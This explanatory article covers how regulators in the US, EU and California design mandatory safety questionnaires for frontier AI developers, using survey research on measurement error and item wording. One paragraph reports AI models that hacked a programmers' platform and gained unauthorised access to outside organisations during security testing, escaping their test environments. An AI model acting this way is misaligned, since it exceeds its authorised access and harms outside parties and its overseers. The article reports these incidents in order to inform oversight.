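# Designing mandatory safety questionnaires for AI developers

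## What do governments require AI developers to report, and what makes an answer good data?

A mandatory safety questionnaire is a set of questions that an AI developer must answer by law about how it builds, tests and protects its models. The US Department of Commerce sent one to American companies in January 2024, the European Commission sent its first in August 2026, and California has had ongoing reporting requirements since the start of 2026. Most of the questions concern frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, although each law sets that threshold differently.

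Suppose a regulator asks three developers how many people can access the weights of their most capable model. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's permission. Company A answers 40, because it counted employees with standing access. Company B answers 400, because it counted everyone who could get access by asking a manager. Company C answers 90, because it counted both employees and contractors with standing access. Each answer is defensible, but the companies counted different groups, so the regulator still does not know which one guards its model most tightly.

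Suppose the regulator wanted to count everyone, contractors included, who could have copied the weights on 30 June without asking anybody, and the true numbers are 55 for A, 30 for B and 90 for C. Survey statisticians call the difference between the answer given and the true value of what the regulator wanted to measure *measurement error*. It is −15 for A, +370 for B and zero for C. They call an answer *accurate* when that error is small, and answers *comparable* when a difference between two of them reflects a difference between the companies rather than in how they read the question. These answers are not comparable, because B reports the most people with access but has the fewest.

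Write each answer *y* as the true value *t* plus an error *e*. For two companies, then,

*y*(A) − *y*(B) = [*t*(A) − *t*(B)] + [*e*(A) − *e*(B)],

which in the example comes to −360 = 25 − 385. Comparability only requires the two errors to be about equal, while accuracy requires each of them to be near zero. If all three companies had forgotten their contractors, and each employed 15, every answer would be 15 too low and the ranking would still come out right. A regulator that wants to know who is most careful can live with that. A regulator that has set a limit of 50 people cannot, because A would report 40 and pass.

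Many safety questions ask for a description rather than a number, but the answers can have the same faults. For example, two companies may describe the same kind of test, though one ran it on the finished product and the other on a version three months older.

A questionnaire of this sort is an *establishment survey*, in which respondents answer for a business or other organisation, mostly from its records. National statistical offices use such surveys to measure employment, sales and investment. The person filling in the form looks up something the company recorded for its own purposes and fits it to the question, whereas people answering a household survey describe their own lives. Statisticians call a question, together with its definitions, instructions and permitted answers, an *item*. The date or span of time that the answer must describe is the *reference period*. The regulator in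 the example wrote a question but left out most of the other parts of the item.

Establishment surveys often sample from thousands of firms, so some of the error in their results comes from chance in which firms are selected. A regulator can question every AI developer above its reporting thresholds because there are so few. In a proposal published in the Federal Register (2024), the Commerce Department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds. Questioning all of them eliminates sampling error, and if they all reply, any errors in the data come from the answers or from what the regulator does with them.

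Two more terms recur in all the instruments. A *model evaluation* tests what a model can do or tends to do. The developer gives the model a batch of tasks, such as finding flaws in software, and scores the results. Red-teaming is a common kind of evaluation in which testers act as adversaries and try to provoke harmful output or expose weaknesses. *Safeguards* are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as trained refusals and filters. A test score can depend heavily on whether the safeguards were on. Safeguards also give little protection once a thief has the weights and can remove them, which is one reason regulators ask about security and testing on the same form.

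### The American survey of 2024

The earliest instrument is also the closest in form to an ordinary business survey. In an executive order of 30 October 2023, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to require information from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These were broadly applicable models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed at a high level, or could easily be modified to do so, on tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. Models that fit this description counted even if they had safeguards. The department relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president gather information on industry's ability to support national defence. Its Bureau of Industry and Security already used the statute to survey industries about employment, supply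 chains and finances. On 26 January 2024, the bureau issued a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models.

The executive order fixed the topics. Companies had to report:

- current and planned training of such models, with the physical and cyber protections around it;
- who owned and possessed the weights, and how the company guarded them;
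- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done to meet its safety objectives;
- anything else bearing on the models' safety and reliability or on national security.

The bureau was most specific about the tests. It wanted to know about red-teaming in four areas: whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and whether a model could replicate itself.

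In September 2024 the bureau proposed turning this single survey into a two-step quarterly reporting process. A company would first notify the bureau by email if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 computational operations, or acquiring a computing cluster above a certain size, or planned to do either within six months. A notification due on 15 April would cover plans up to 15 October. The bureau would then send its questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing further to report would confirm this each quarter, and could stop after seven quarters in a row.

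The proposal carefully specified who had to report. One note instructed companies to count a multiply-accumulate step, a multiplication followed by an addition, as two operations. Without the note, two developers with identical training runs of 6 × 10^25 such steps could report different totals. One could report 6 × 10^25 operations and fall below the threshold, while the other reported 1.2 × 10^26 and came under the rule.

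The proposal was less careful with the questions themselves. It defined red-teaming, weights and training, but not the "sophisticated threats" that companies would have to describe their protections against, or the "safety objectives" that their measures served. It left the wording of the questions to instructions that would follow each notification, and it did not require the bureau to ask every company the same things. This would suit an investigator who wants to follow up on anything odd in one company's notification, but it would have made the answers of fifteen companies hard to compare.

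President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes it as repealed. That September, the department still listed its proposed rule for quarterly reports at the final-rule stage, according to a regulatory agenda reproduced in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). But an agenda entry doesn't commit a department to act, and the proposal cited the revoked order as part of its legal authority. Without a final rule, the quarterly reports did not begin, so the federal government has collected only one round of answers, from early 2024. Outsiders cannot judge how comparable those answers were, because the Defense Production Act bars their publication unless the president decides otherwise.

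### The European requests of August 2026

The EU's AI Act reaches more companies because it covers every provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform many different tasks and be used in many products. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) says that all of these providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models, those that may pose "systemic risks", must also address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* puts the threshold for this group at 10^25 training operations. That is a tenth of the American figure, so a company could have to give the EU information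 about a model that the Commerce proposal would not have covered.

Until August 2026 the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these providers, depended on their cooperation. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had announced that requests for information would "become mandatory" from that month, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The office sent the first requests on 24 August under the title "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, adds in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies whose models carry systemic risk received extra questions about the obligations specific to them.

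Accounts differ on who received which questions. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) cites a Commission spokesman as saying that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and how they train their models. In AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), a spokesman describes questionnaires mostly about safety and copyright. But in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen said the security questions went to some developers of the most advanced models and the copyright questions to the 30 or more companies. A common set of questions, with extra ones for the riskiest models, would fit Mätzler's account and most of the others. It is unclear whether the common set included anything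 on safety, and the Commission did not name the recipients.

On the security side Virkkunen mentioned these topics:

- how developers protect a model, physically and digitally, against theft by people or by an AI;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with the safety advice that outsiders give them;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

None of these is yet specific enough to be a questionnaire item. For example, one developer might give an outside evaluator a month with the public product, and another might give it three days with a version that has no safeguards. Both could truthfully report that they gave outside evaluators access. To compare them, a regulator would have to ask separately about the version, the length of access and the permitted tests, and perhaps whether the evaluator was free to publish.

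The choice of recipients also makes the evidence harder to compare. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the security request did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them. The copyright letters went to developers that had not published their training summary or had ignored informal queries. This makes sense for enforcement because it spares companies that have already explained themselves. But it leaves the AI Office with formal answers from some companies and records of conversations with others, and differences between the two may come from how the Office collected them.

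The law leaves the form of these requests almost entirely open. *Article 91*, as reproduced by the European Commission, lets the Commission ask for the documentation that providers must already keep, or for any additional information it needs to assess compliance. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The article does not require the AI Office to define terms, fix a reference period or put the same question to two companies, but it does not prevent the office from doing all three.

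Developers should already have much of the information a questionnaire would request. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers must draw up and maintain technical documentation, including details of the development process, and give it to the AI Office on request. Companies can supply these documents quickly, but the documents are useful for comparison only to the extent that companies recorded the same facts in the same way.

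In July, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had hacked a platform for programmers during security testing, and Anthropic acknowledged that its own had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. By October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had reported that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays that report, the AI Office sent the requests after judging that the documents the companies had disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. This matters for question design because a company that believes a test lies outside the law may leave it out of an answer that it regards as complete.

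### California, other states and Congress

California's law, SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Some duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law creates two kinds of reports, both of which go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services.

One stream of reports covers critical safety incidents, such as a theft of model weights that leads to death or injury. Under the statutory text that Counsel Stack reproduces, the reporting form must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Developers must normally file within 15 days of discovering the incident. Members of the public can report through the same mechanism.

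The date should be easy to compare across companies, provided that everyone gives the date the incident happened and not the date it was discovered. The internal-use field is close to a yes-or-no item. The field for reasons is the most difficult, because a company must first decide that the event meets the legal definition. If two companies have equivalent events and only the more cautious one decides that its event meets the definition, the office would see one incident at that company and none at the other.

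The other stream covers a developer's internal use of its own model, for example to write code or do research, sometimes before any release. The state's portal, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, quotes the requirement that a large developer send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies. The same page calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The provision makes reporting mandatory but does little to standardize it, since one company may report on January to March and another on the whole half-year. And because the requirement applies to "any assessment", a company that reports little may have found little risk or may have seldom looked for it.

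Other American legislatures have taken similar steps. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois has since adopted its own law on frontier developers. Bills now before Congress include one that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced on 24 September 2026. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026), it would set up a permanent AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department and back its rules with daily penalties.

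### Answers for totals and answers for enforcement

All these instruments borrow the form of an establishment survey, but most of them do not have its purpose. A statistical office collects answers in order to publish totals and averages, and has no interest in any one firm. This makes it tolerant of certain errors. If 1,000 firms misstate their spending by about 10 per cent each, in random directions, the error in the average is roughly 10 divided by the square root of 1,000, or 0.3 per cent. With 15 firms it is still 2.6 per cent. For a regulator deciding whether one particular company has met its obligations, the error stays at 10 per cent, however many others replied. (Nor does averaging help the statistical office when every firm errs in the same direction.)

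The purpose of a request also changes how an answer can affect the company that gives it. AFP describes the European requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes the rules for proceedings that may end in a fine, including written observations on preliminary findings and access to the file. Those rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, two weeks before the first requests went out. Article 91 allows lawyers to supply the information on a company's behalf, but the company stays fully responsible for it. A lawyer answering the AI Office has much more reason than a payroll clerk answering a statistical office to weigh how a sentence would read in such a file, and may prefer vague statements that nobody can prove wrong to precise ones.

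The American instruments mix the two purposes. The Commerce survey ran under the same clearance as the bureau's ordinary industry surveys and carried the same promise of confidentiality. But the bureau also wanted the answers to decide which models were secure enough for defence products, which meant judging individual companies. In California, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report of anonymised and aggregated information on incidents, beginning in 2027. The office or the attorney general may also send the individual companies' incident reports behind those totals to the legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government.

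## How does a company produce an answer, and where do errors enter?

The three companies that counted access to their weights gave different kinds of answer because each read the question differently. A company can also read a question as the regulator meant it and still answer wrongly, perhaps because nobody kept the record or because the form went to someone who didn't know where to find the information.

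Research on these errors began with individuals. In 1984 the psychologist Roger Tourangeau divided answering a survey question into four steps. Someone asked how often they saw a doctor last year has to work out what counts as a doctor (comprehension), recall the visits (retrieval), decide whether they remember well enough to answer (judgment) and give a number (communication). In 1991 Edwards and Cantor adapted the model to businesses by adding steps for making records and for choosing whether to answer from memory or records.

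Both versions describe one person answering one question. In *A Hybrid Response Process Model for Business Surveys* (2010), US Census Bureau researchers Willimack and Nichols placed that person inside an organisation. They kept Tourangeau's four steps and surrounded them with four more that depend mainly on the company.

| Tourangeau, individuals | Edwards and Cantor, businesses | Willimack and Nichols, businesses |
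|---|---|---|
| | Forming memories and records | 1. Forming memories and records |
| | | 2. Choosing the respondent |
| | | 3. Setting priorities |
| Comprehension | Comprehension | 4. Comprehension |
| | Choosing memory or records | (part of step 5) |
| Retrieval | Retrieval or record look-up | 5. Retrieval |
| Judgment | Judgment | 6. Judgment |
| Communication | Communication | 7. Communication |
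| | | 8. Releasing the data |

Their evidence comes from visits to 30 companies in 1998 and 1999. They approached 37 of the 1,100 largest US employers and typically spent at least three hours with the staff who filled in government forms. The interviews were unstructured, and the researchers hand-picked the companies to cover many industries and levels of cooperation. The study therefore shows what can happen in a large company, but not how often it happens. A senior Census Bureau executive attended the meetings, which may have discouraged people from admitting to guesswork. The forms asked mostly for numbers, and Willimack and Nichols left open whether the model suits other kinds of question. Many safety questions don't ask for numbers, but one that asks how many people have access to weights is a fair test of the model.

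### One question, eight steps

The question reads, "How many people could copy the weights of your most capable model on 30 June?" There are good reasons to ask it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks insiders among the most significant risks for weight theft, and cites a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND that prioritised cutting the number of authorised staff. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, want developers to tell regulators how many people have each level of access.

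Suppose two new developers, D and E, receive the question in mid-August. The regulator again wants to count everyone, including contractors, who could have copied the weights without asking anybody. The true number at both companies is 60, and everyone involved is honest.

The first errors enter when a company decides what to record, before anyone has written the question. Willimack and Nichols found that companies keep records to manage the business, satisfy regulators and follow accounting standards. If a question asks for information that none of these purposes requires, the company may have no record of it. Many of the 30 companies had no record of which county a site was in, and companies that operated as networks, such as those in communications and finance, did not assign revenue to individual sites because they did not manage the business site by site. D's storage system logs every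 change of permissions with a date because its security team investigates incidents. E only needs to know who has access now, and its system overwrites the old list. Six people have gained access since 30 June and two have lost it, so E's only record shows 64 people instead of the 60 who had access on that date.

Next, somebody has to *receive the form*. Regulators often address a particular person, but the company decides who answers, as Edwards and DesRoches point out in *Data Collection Methods in Establishment Surveys*. In the American study this was usually an accountant in a financial reporting group, often one who had held the post for two years or less. Some companies gave the form to new staff as training. The researchers rarely found the same person handling two consecutive economic censuses, which are five years apart. D sends the question to the engineer who administers its storage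 system, while E sends it to a lawyer who handles all letters from governments and has never used the storage system.

Both companies then decide how much *priority* to give the question. Financial reporting staff put requests from management and investors first, and rank statistical surveys fifth of six, below regulatory filings. A safety questionnaire that carries fines should rank higher than a statistical survey, but answering it still takes time from a few engineers who have other work. D gives its engineer two days. E is about to release a model, so its lawyer can expect only one short reply from engineering.

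The wording may have changed by the time someone with the data *interprets the question*. Bavdaž's *Sources of Measurement Errors in Business Surveys* followed a mandatory quarterly trade survey through 28 Slovenian businesses in 2005. Some respondents gave colleagues the whole form, others copied a page or emailed an excerpt, and some passed on only their own interpretation. Suppose E's lawyer asks an engineer, "How many employees have access to the weights?" The question mentions only employees, so the engineer leaves out 14 contractors and counts 50 people.

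Even the original wording is ambiguous. "People" might include a partner's staff. According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI wrote in October 2023 that it did not distribute its unreleased weights beyond itself and Microsoft. The word would presumably exclude AI agents, although *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) describes models that now have authorised access to networks and documents, much as employees do. "Most capable model" is also ambiguous. Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. If the reference date had been 31 March, companies in that position might have differed over whether to describe their best public model or their best model of any kind.

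*Retrieval* requires the respondent to know that a record exists, have access to it and be able to extract the right part. If any of these fails, the information is unavailable to that respondent, though a colleague might be able to get it. D's engineer merges the permission lists from two computing clusters by name. E's engineer has less time and adds the two totals. This counts the three employees who are on both lists twice, so E's count rises to 53.

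E's lawyer now has to *judge* whether 53 is good enough. She notices that the list dates from August, learns from the personnel department that the group has grown by four since June, and subtracts four. This is normal behaviour. The companies that Willimack and Nichols visited estimated figures they did not hold rather than leave a blank, for example by dividing revenue among sites in proportion to payroll, sometimes without the Census Bureau's knowledge. E's figure is now 49, and its total error is

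4 − 14 + 3 − 4 = −11.

The estimate exactly cancelled the error from the overwritten list but left the other two in place. A regulator who sees only "49" cannot work out any of this.

When *communicating* the answer, a company has to fit it into the space and format provided. Some census forms asked for percentages in whole numbers. One company objected that its revenue was so large that even a share rounded to zero was a substantial amount of money, and another ignored the instruction and added a decimal place. The safety question comes with no instructions on precision or estimates, so D's engineer writes "60" and E's lawyer writes "about 50".

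Finally, someone senior decides whether to *release* the answer. Managers in the large American companies commonly compared the figures with annual reports and other public filings, and tried to reconcile any differences so that outsiders got a consistent picture. This works well for revenue, because the public figure has been audited. But E's general counsel finds only a page on the company's website, where the company promises that "fewer than 50 employees" have access, and uses that phrase instead. The phrase is true, since 46 of the 60 people with access were employees, but it makes E look more careful to the regulator than D, which has the same number of people with access and answered "60".

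### The second time the question arrives

If the regulator asks again next quarter, E's lawyer will probably open the August file and repeat what she did. All the repeat respondents in the American study used their earlier answers as a guide. This makes it more likely that a change in the figure reflects a change in the company, but it also repeats old mistakes. Bavdaž (2006), in *The Response Process in Recurring Business Surveys*, found that many of the Slovenian respondents no longer read the whole questionnaire, but scanned it for changes and went straight to last quarter's notes. One had used the same percentage breakdown every quarter and recalculated it only because a researcher was coming. The new figures were significantly different. He said his data would be much more accurate from then on because he would use the new percentages every time.

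Most of these respondents had been unsure about many items the first time. They expected the statistical office to comment, generally heard nothing, and concluded that their approach was acceptable. Some came to believe that the office was satisfied with data they knew to be poor. The first round of answers therefore deserves far more of a regulator's attention than later rounds. The European AI Office is at that stage with the requests it sent in August 2026. If it accepts "fewer than 50 employees" without comment, it is likely to receive the same phrase again.

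A change of respondent is another chance to correct the method. In Slovenia, some new respondents rejected their predecessors' procedures and built their own. But the change may also make the reported figure jump, even if nothing else is different.

### Why accounting questions work

Companies answer most census items more accurately than the question about weights. The staff who answer them are mostly accountants, and large US companies keep their books according to Generally Accepted Accounting Principles, the common rules for financial statements. Accountants who were unsure what an item meant assumed the accounting definition, which was usually correct because most items followed it. Two companies reporting revenue therefore use the same rules to record it and to interpret the question.

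The same people had much more trouble with "establishment", which the shared standard did not cover. The Census Bureau uses the term for a business presence at one physical location. Retailers that tracked profit by shop understood it correctly, but other companies took it to mean a whole division with many sites, and in networked industries it did not correspond to anything that managers used. Willimack and Nichols describe these staff as well trained and conscientious, so carelessness is not a good explanation for the inconsistent answers.

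AI safety has no such standard. Delaney and colleagues propose a common format for reports on the internal use of models, because the laws in California and New York leave much of the content to developers. Developers' own commitments do not provide a shared measure either. One company promises "strong access controls", which is too vague for a regulator to compare with another company's controls. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which quotes this promise, scores the company's framework at zero for quantitative security thresholds.

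Better definitions would solve only part of this problem. Even if the regulator defined "people" and "copy" perfectly, E would still have no list for 30 June. Respondents may also keep using the definitions they know, as the accountants did. At a company where "access" normally means permission to run a model, an engineer may still count everyone who can send it a prompt.

### Unable and unwilling

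Respondents may give wrong answers because they can't give better ones or because they decide that doing so isn't worth the effort. Giesen and Hak (2013), in *Not Willing, Not Able*, studied both problems in the Dutch Structural Business Survey, a mandatory annual form on revenue, costs and staff with an average of 128 items. They watched eleven respondents fill it in and interviewed twelve others afterwards. They were able to check every item with the respondent on ten forms, and found that 23 per cent of the items were wrong. Ten forms are too few to give a reliable error rate, and one misreading can cause several errors, but the legal requirement to answer evidently did not ensure accuracy.

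Some errors arose because respondents knew little about accounting or because the survey asked for quantities that their businesses did not track (one complained about "idiotic questions" on steel and copper wire). But medium and larger firms also left blanks that they could have filled. Most respondents only had to find an invoice from the power company to split heating costs between gas and electricity, but many didn't bother. Several said they had made very rough estimates or knowingly reported wrong figures because working out the right ones took too long. They often excused this by saying that one firm's figure hardly mattered to a national total, an excuse that doesn't apply to an AI developer answering its regulator.

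*Implications of the Business Context for Survey Questionnaire Development and Design* (Willimack, 2017) reproduces Bavdaž's scale for respondents' ability to answer. When data are easily accessible, respondents tend to give an exact figure. When they have to generate or estimate the data, they are likely to give anything from a solid estimate to a rough approximation. When the data do not exist, the regulator can expect a blunder or no answer.

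The distinction matters because the remedies differ. The threat of a fine might persuade E to give its engineer two days, but it cannot recover an overwritten list, and it might tempt E to present an estimate as a fact. Even with unwilling respondents, pressure raises the response rate more reliably than it improves the quality of the answers. Fewer than half of the businesses in the Slovenian survey replied before the first reminder. The final rate exceeded 90 per cent, but a third of the forms needed some correction or follow-up, and some reluctant respondents gave in and sent very rough estimates.

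The line between the two is not sharp. Giesen and Hak describe a mismatch between the effort an answer requires and the effort the company provides. E, for example, could perhaps recover its June list from backups if somebody spent a week on it. If a company has the figure but prefers not to disclose it, that is strategic vagueness, which has different causes. A regulator cannot tell from a blank field which problem it faces. Giesen and Burger write in *Measuring and Understanding Response Quality in the Structural Business Survey Questionnaires* that a blank can mean that the item does not apply, that the figure rounds to zero, or that finding it would take more effort than the respondent can or will spend. A form could separate these cases by offering "we hold no record for this date" and "we hold a record but have not compiled it" as distinct answers.

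Bavdaž's typology also divides errors by how much control the surveying agency has over their source. The agency has only indirect influence over the people in the business and their working environment, which includes the records. It directly controls its own staff, the questionnaire and accompanying materials, and the survey's procedures, such as how often it asks. Staff can introduce errors through the advice they give. Slovenian officials told several respondents that reusing an old percentage breakdown was fine, and persuaded another to put her company's foreign sales in the wrong category. An AI regulator could cause similar errors. If an official tells E over the phone that the August list is acceptable but says nothing to D, the regulator has made their answers incomparable. It can avoid this by sending every clarification to every developer.

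### What to settle before asking

A regulator should find out what records exist before it writes the question. It may only need to ask engineers at a few developers which systems hold copies of the weights, what the permission lists contain and how long the companies keep those lists. Pretesting the wording is a separate, later step. If only some companies can produce a list for a past date, the regulator might ask everyone for the current list and the changes since June, and work out the June list itself. Willimack and Nichols suggest having the agency make common estimates in this way, instead of the companies, because applying one method to everyone removes the variation between respondents.

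The form should also *name the role that must answer each module*, or group of questions on one subject. Job titles differ between companies, so it is safer to describe the function. For example, questions on weights go to a person who can grant access to them, and questions on evaluations go to whoever ran the tests. This will not always work. Willimack and Nichols cite earlier research in which someone else often answered even after the agency had identified the best-informed person. The regulator can at least ask who supplied each figure and whether that person saw the original question. It can also print the definitions on the same page as the question so that they are forwarded together, which might have kept E's 14 contractors in the count.

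Companies will seldom change their records just because they expect a question. Only one of the 28 Slovenian businesses had done so, mainly because of another legal requirement. If a regulator wants dated access records, it will probably have to require them in advance. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics took a gentler approach, influencing developers of payroll software to build in the data it collected. An AI regulator could try the same with suppliers of access-management software.

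Giving advance notice of the reference date is riskier. A company that knows the date could withdraw access from half its staff on 29 June and restore it on 1 July. Requiring a continuous access log and choosing the date afterwards would be better. The log would help anyone looking for an employee to bribe, so it should probably stay with the company, which would report only the counts.

Finally, the regulator should plan for legal review before answers are released. The Slovenian respondents often signed the form themselves or got a signature from a superior who checked nothing, but a developer that faces fines for misleading answers will have its lawyers review every line. This takes time, and a form can also spend days moving between departments, which is why the companies in the American study preferred a fixed calendar date to a deadline counted from receipt. Legal review can catch real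 errors, so the regulator should not try to prevent it. It can ask for the number in one field and counsel's explanation in another, and require signatures from both the person who compiled the figure and the person who released it. Nearly all the American respondents already kept working papers showing their sources and calculations. If the law required developers to preserve theirs, the regulator could ask E for the file and find the 49, along with the email that left out the contractors.

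## How should questions about security and internal practice be worded and tested?

Good records don't help if a company answers a different question from the one the regulator meant. The effect of wording is usually hard to measure, because agencies often change other things at the same time. But in November 2025 the US Census Bureau replaced a few words in a question about AI, and the reported figure rose by about 70 per cent.

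### What a few words did to the AI adoption rate

The U.S. Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers about 1.2 million American businesses. From September 2023 it asked them whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" during the previous two weeks. The bureau meant this wording to leave out simple tasks like drafting emails, according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). A later version asked about AI "in any of its business functions". Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, puts the rate of AI use at 10 per cent in September 2025 under the old wording and 17.3 per cent under the new one.

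Some of the increase must be real, since more businesses were adopting AI. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, calculates that the rate under the old wording rose by 3.9 percentage points in the year to September, or about a third of a point a month. Two more months at that pace would explain less than one point of the seven-point increase. This before-and-after comparison was not randomised, but it is hard to think of anything other than the change in wording that could have produced the rest.

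The change in wording also affected some industries much more than others. Allen reports that AI use rose by 10.6 points (47 per cent) in professional services and by 7.5 points (159 per cent) in manufacturing. These figures imply that reported use rose from about 23 to 33 per cent in professional services and from about 5 to 12 per cent in manufacturing. Professional firms were nearly five times as likely as manufacturers to report using AI under the old wording, but less than three times as likely under the new one, so no single correction factor would convert one set of answers into the other.

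The reason is that most businesses use AI outside production. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 52 per cent of the businesses using AI had it in sales and marketing, while production was among the least common uses. The old question was a reasonable way to measure AI use in production, but readers took the answers as a measure of AI use overall. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), several early papers treated the low rates as evidence that AI was spreading slowly among firms.

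Even the new wording may miss a good deal of AI use. The main European survey lists eight AI technologies and asks whether the firm uses any of them for any purpose. Economists at the St. Louis Fed used the relationship between narrow and broad use in Europe to estimate what a broad question would have found in America in early 2025. They got 34 per cent, twice what the Census Bureau found at the end of that year. Perhaps a list reminds people of software they wouldn't have thought to call AI. A regulator that asks whether staff "use AI agents internally" should expect the same problem, and would do better to list the kinds of work it means.

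### Five rules for wording

Most rules for writing questions come from watching people misread drafts. The Census Bureau did a lot of this for its Management and Organizational Practices Survey (MOPS), a mandatory survey of how managers run American factories, first sent out in 2011. MOPS is closer to a safety questionnaire than a survey of sales or payroll would be, because it asks about practices that accountants do not record. *The Management and Organizational Practices Survey (MOPS)* (Buffington, Herrell and Ohlmacher, 2016) describes what went wrong in testing and what the bureau changed.

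The table applies five rules to questions that an AI regulator might ask.

| Rule | Loose item | Repaired item |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about events and counts, not adequacy | Do you revoke access to model weights promptly enough when people leave? | (a) How many people with access to the weights left between 1 April and 30 June? (b) How many of them still had access 24 hours after leaving? |
| Ask one thing per item | Do you log and review access to the weights? | (a) On how many days between 1 April and 30 June did the company log every access to the weights? (b) On how many of those days did a person review the log? |
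| Fix the unit | Has your model had an outside security test? | For each model that the company or a subsidiary trained with more than 10^26 operations, released or not: how many times between 1 April and 30 June did outside testers try to break into the systems holding its weights? |
| Fix the reference period | How often do you test your monitoring of internal AI agents? | On which dates between 1 April and 30 June did staff test whether the monitoring detects forbidden actions by AI agents? |
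| Separate the kinds of "no" | Unauthorised attempts to copy the weights: ___ | Number detected: ___, or one of: none detected, with monitoring throughout; not monitored for all or part of the period; not applicable, because the company held no weights; not known to the person answering |

A company asked whether its controls are *adequate* will say yes, because saying no would admit a failing. Survey researchers call this tendency to give flattering answers social desirability bias, and numeric answer options don't remove it by themselves. An early draft of the MOPS included a question about how many performance indicators a factory monitored, with the options "1-2", "3 or more" and "None". Reviewers at the bureau pointed out that "3 or more" was obviously the best answer. The bureau split it into 3 to 9 and 10 or more, so that a manager who tracked only a few indicators could choose a respectable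 answer below the top one. A regulator can often avoid the problem by asking for the exact number.

A questionnaire that asks how many incidents a company detected also needs to ask how much the company monitored for them, since a company that never looked for break-ins can truthfully report zero.

Double questions are easy to spot when they contain an "and", but harder to spot when the permitted answers combine two things. The MOPS draft included the answer "Somewhat easy (we hit our targets 90% to 99% of the time)". People in the test interviews objected that they could hit a target that often without it being easy. The bureau wanted to measure difficulty, so it dropped the percentages. A regulator would usually want to keep the percentages and drop the difficulty ratings.

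Replacing a label with a criterion helps to specify the *unit*. Many respondents did not understand "family firm", so the bureau asked instead whether the founders or their family members owned at least half of the business. Labels such as "frontier model" and "insider" also need criteria. So does "you", because a developer may train models in one company, employ its researchers through another and keep the weights on a cloud provider's computers.

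If a question asks how often a company does something, the company may describe its policy instead of what it did. It can answer a question about dates between April and June only from what happened. The bureau's reviewers recommended naming the period in every question, but respondents can still misread questions that do this. Many who read "In 2010 and 2015, was the headquarters for this company at the same location" thought the bureau wanted to know whether the company had moved. Questionnaire designers should check that respondents don't take an item with two dates as a question about change.

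As in the Dutch business survey, a single answer on the 2015 MOPS could mean several things. The bureau's testing staff suggested separating "never" from "not applicable" in one set of questions, but the paper form had no room. The online form showed a warning to respondents who left the 2010 answers blank, even if their factory had not existed in 2010. Buffington and colleagues caution that some may have felt compelled to answer anyway.

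"Not known" is a useful answer when it is honest. About 10 to 11 per cent of respondents to the AI question chose "do not know" in late 2025, according to Allen, and without that option some of them would presumably have guessed. But a company can also choose "not known" to avoid answering, so the form can ask anyone who ticks it to name the role of the person who would know.

### Rewriting "Describe your measures to protect model weights"

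A developer could answer this request with two pages on its commitment to security or with a list of products it has bought, and neither would allow a comparison. A short module of closed items, meaning items with a fixed set of permitted answers, would get further. It might begin with these instructions:

*Answer separately for each model that the company or a subsidiary trained with more than 10^26 operations and whose weights it held on 30 June, whether or not it had released the model. "People" means employees, contractors and partners' staff. Count each person once.*

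1. At how many sites, including those of cloud providers, was there a complete copy of the weights on 30 June?
2. How many people could have copied the complete weights on 30 June without anyone else's approval?
3. How many automated accounts, including those of AI agents, could have done so?
4. On how many of the 91 days from 1 April to 30 June did the company log every transfer of weights out of these sites?
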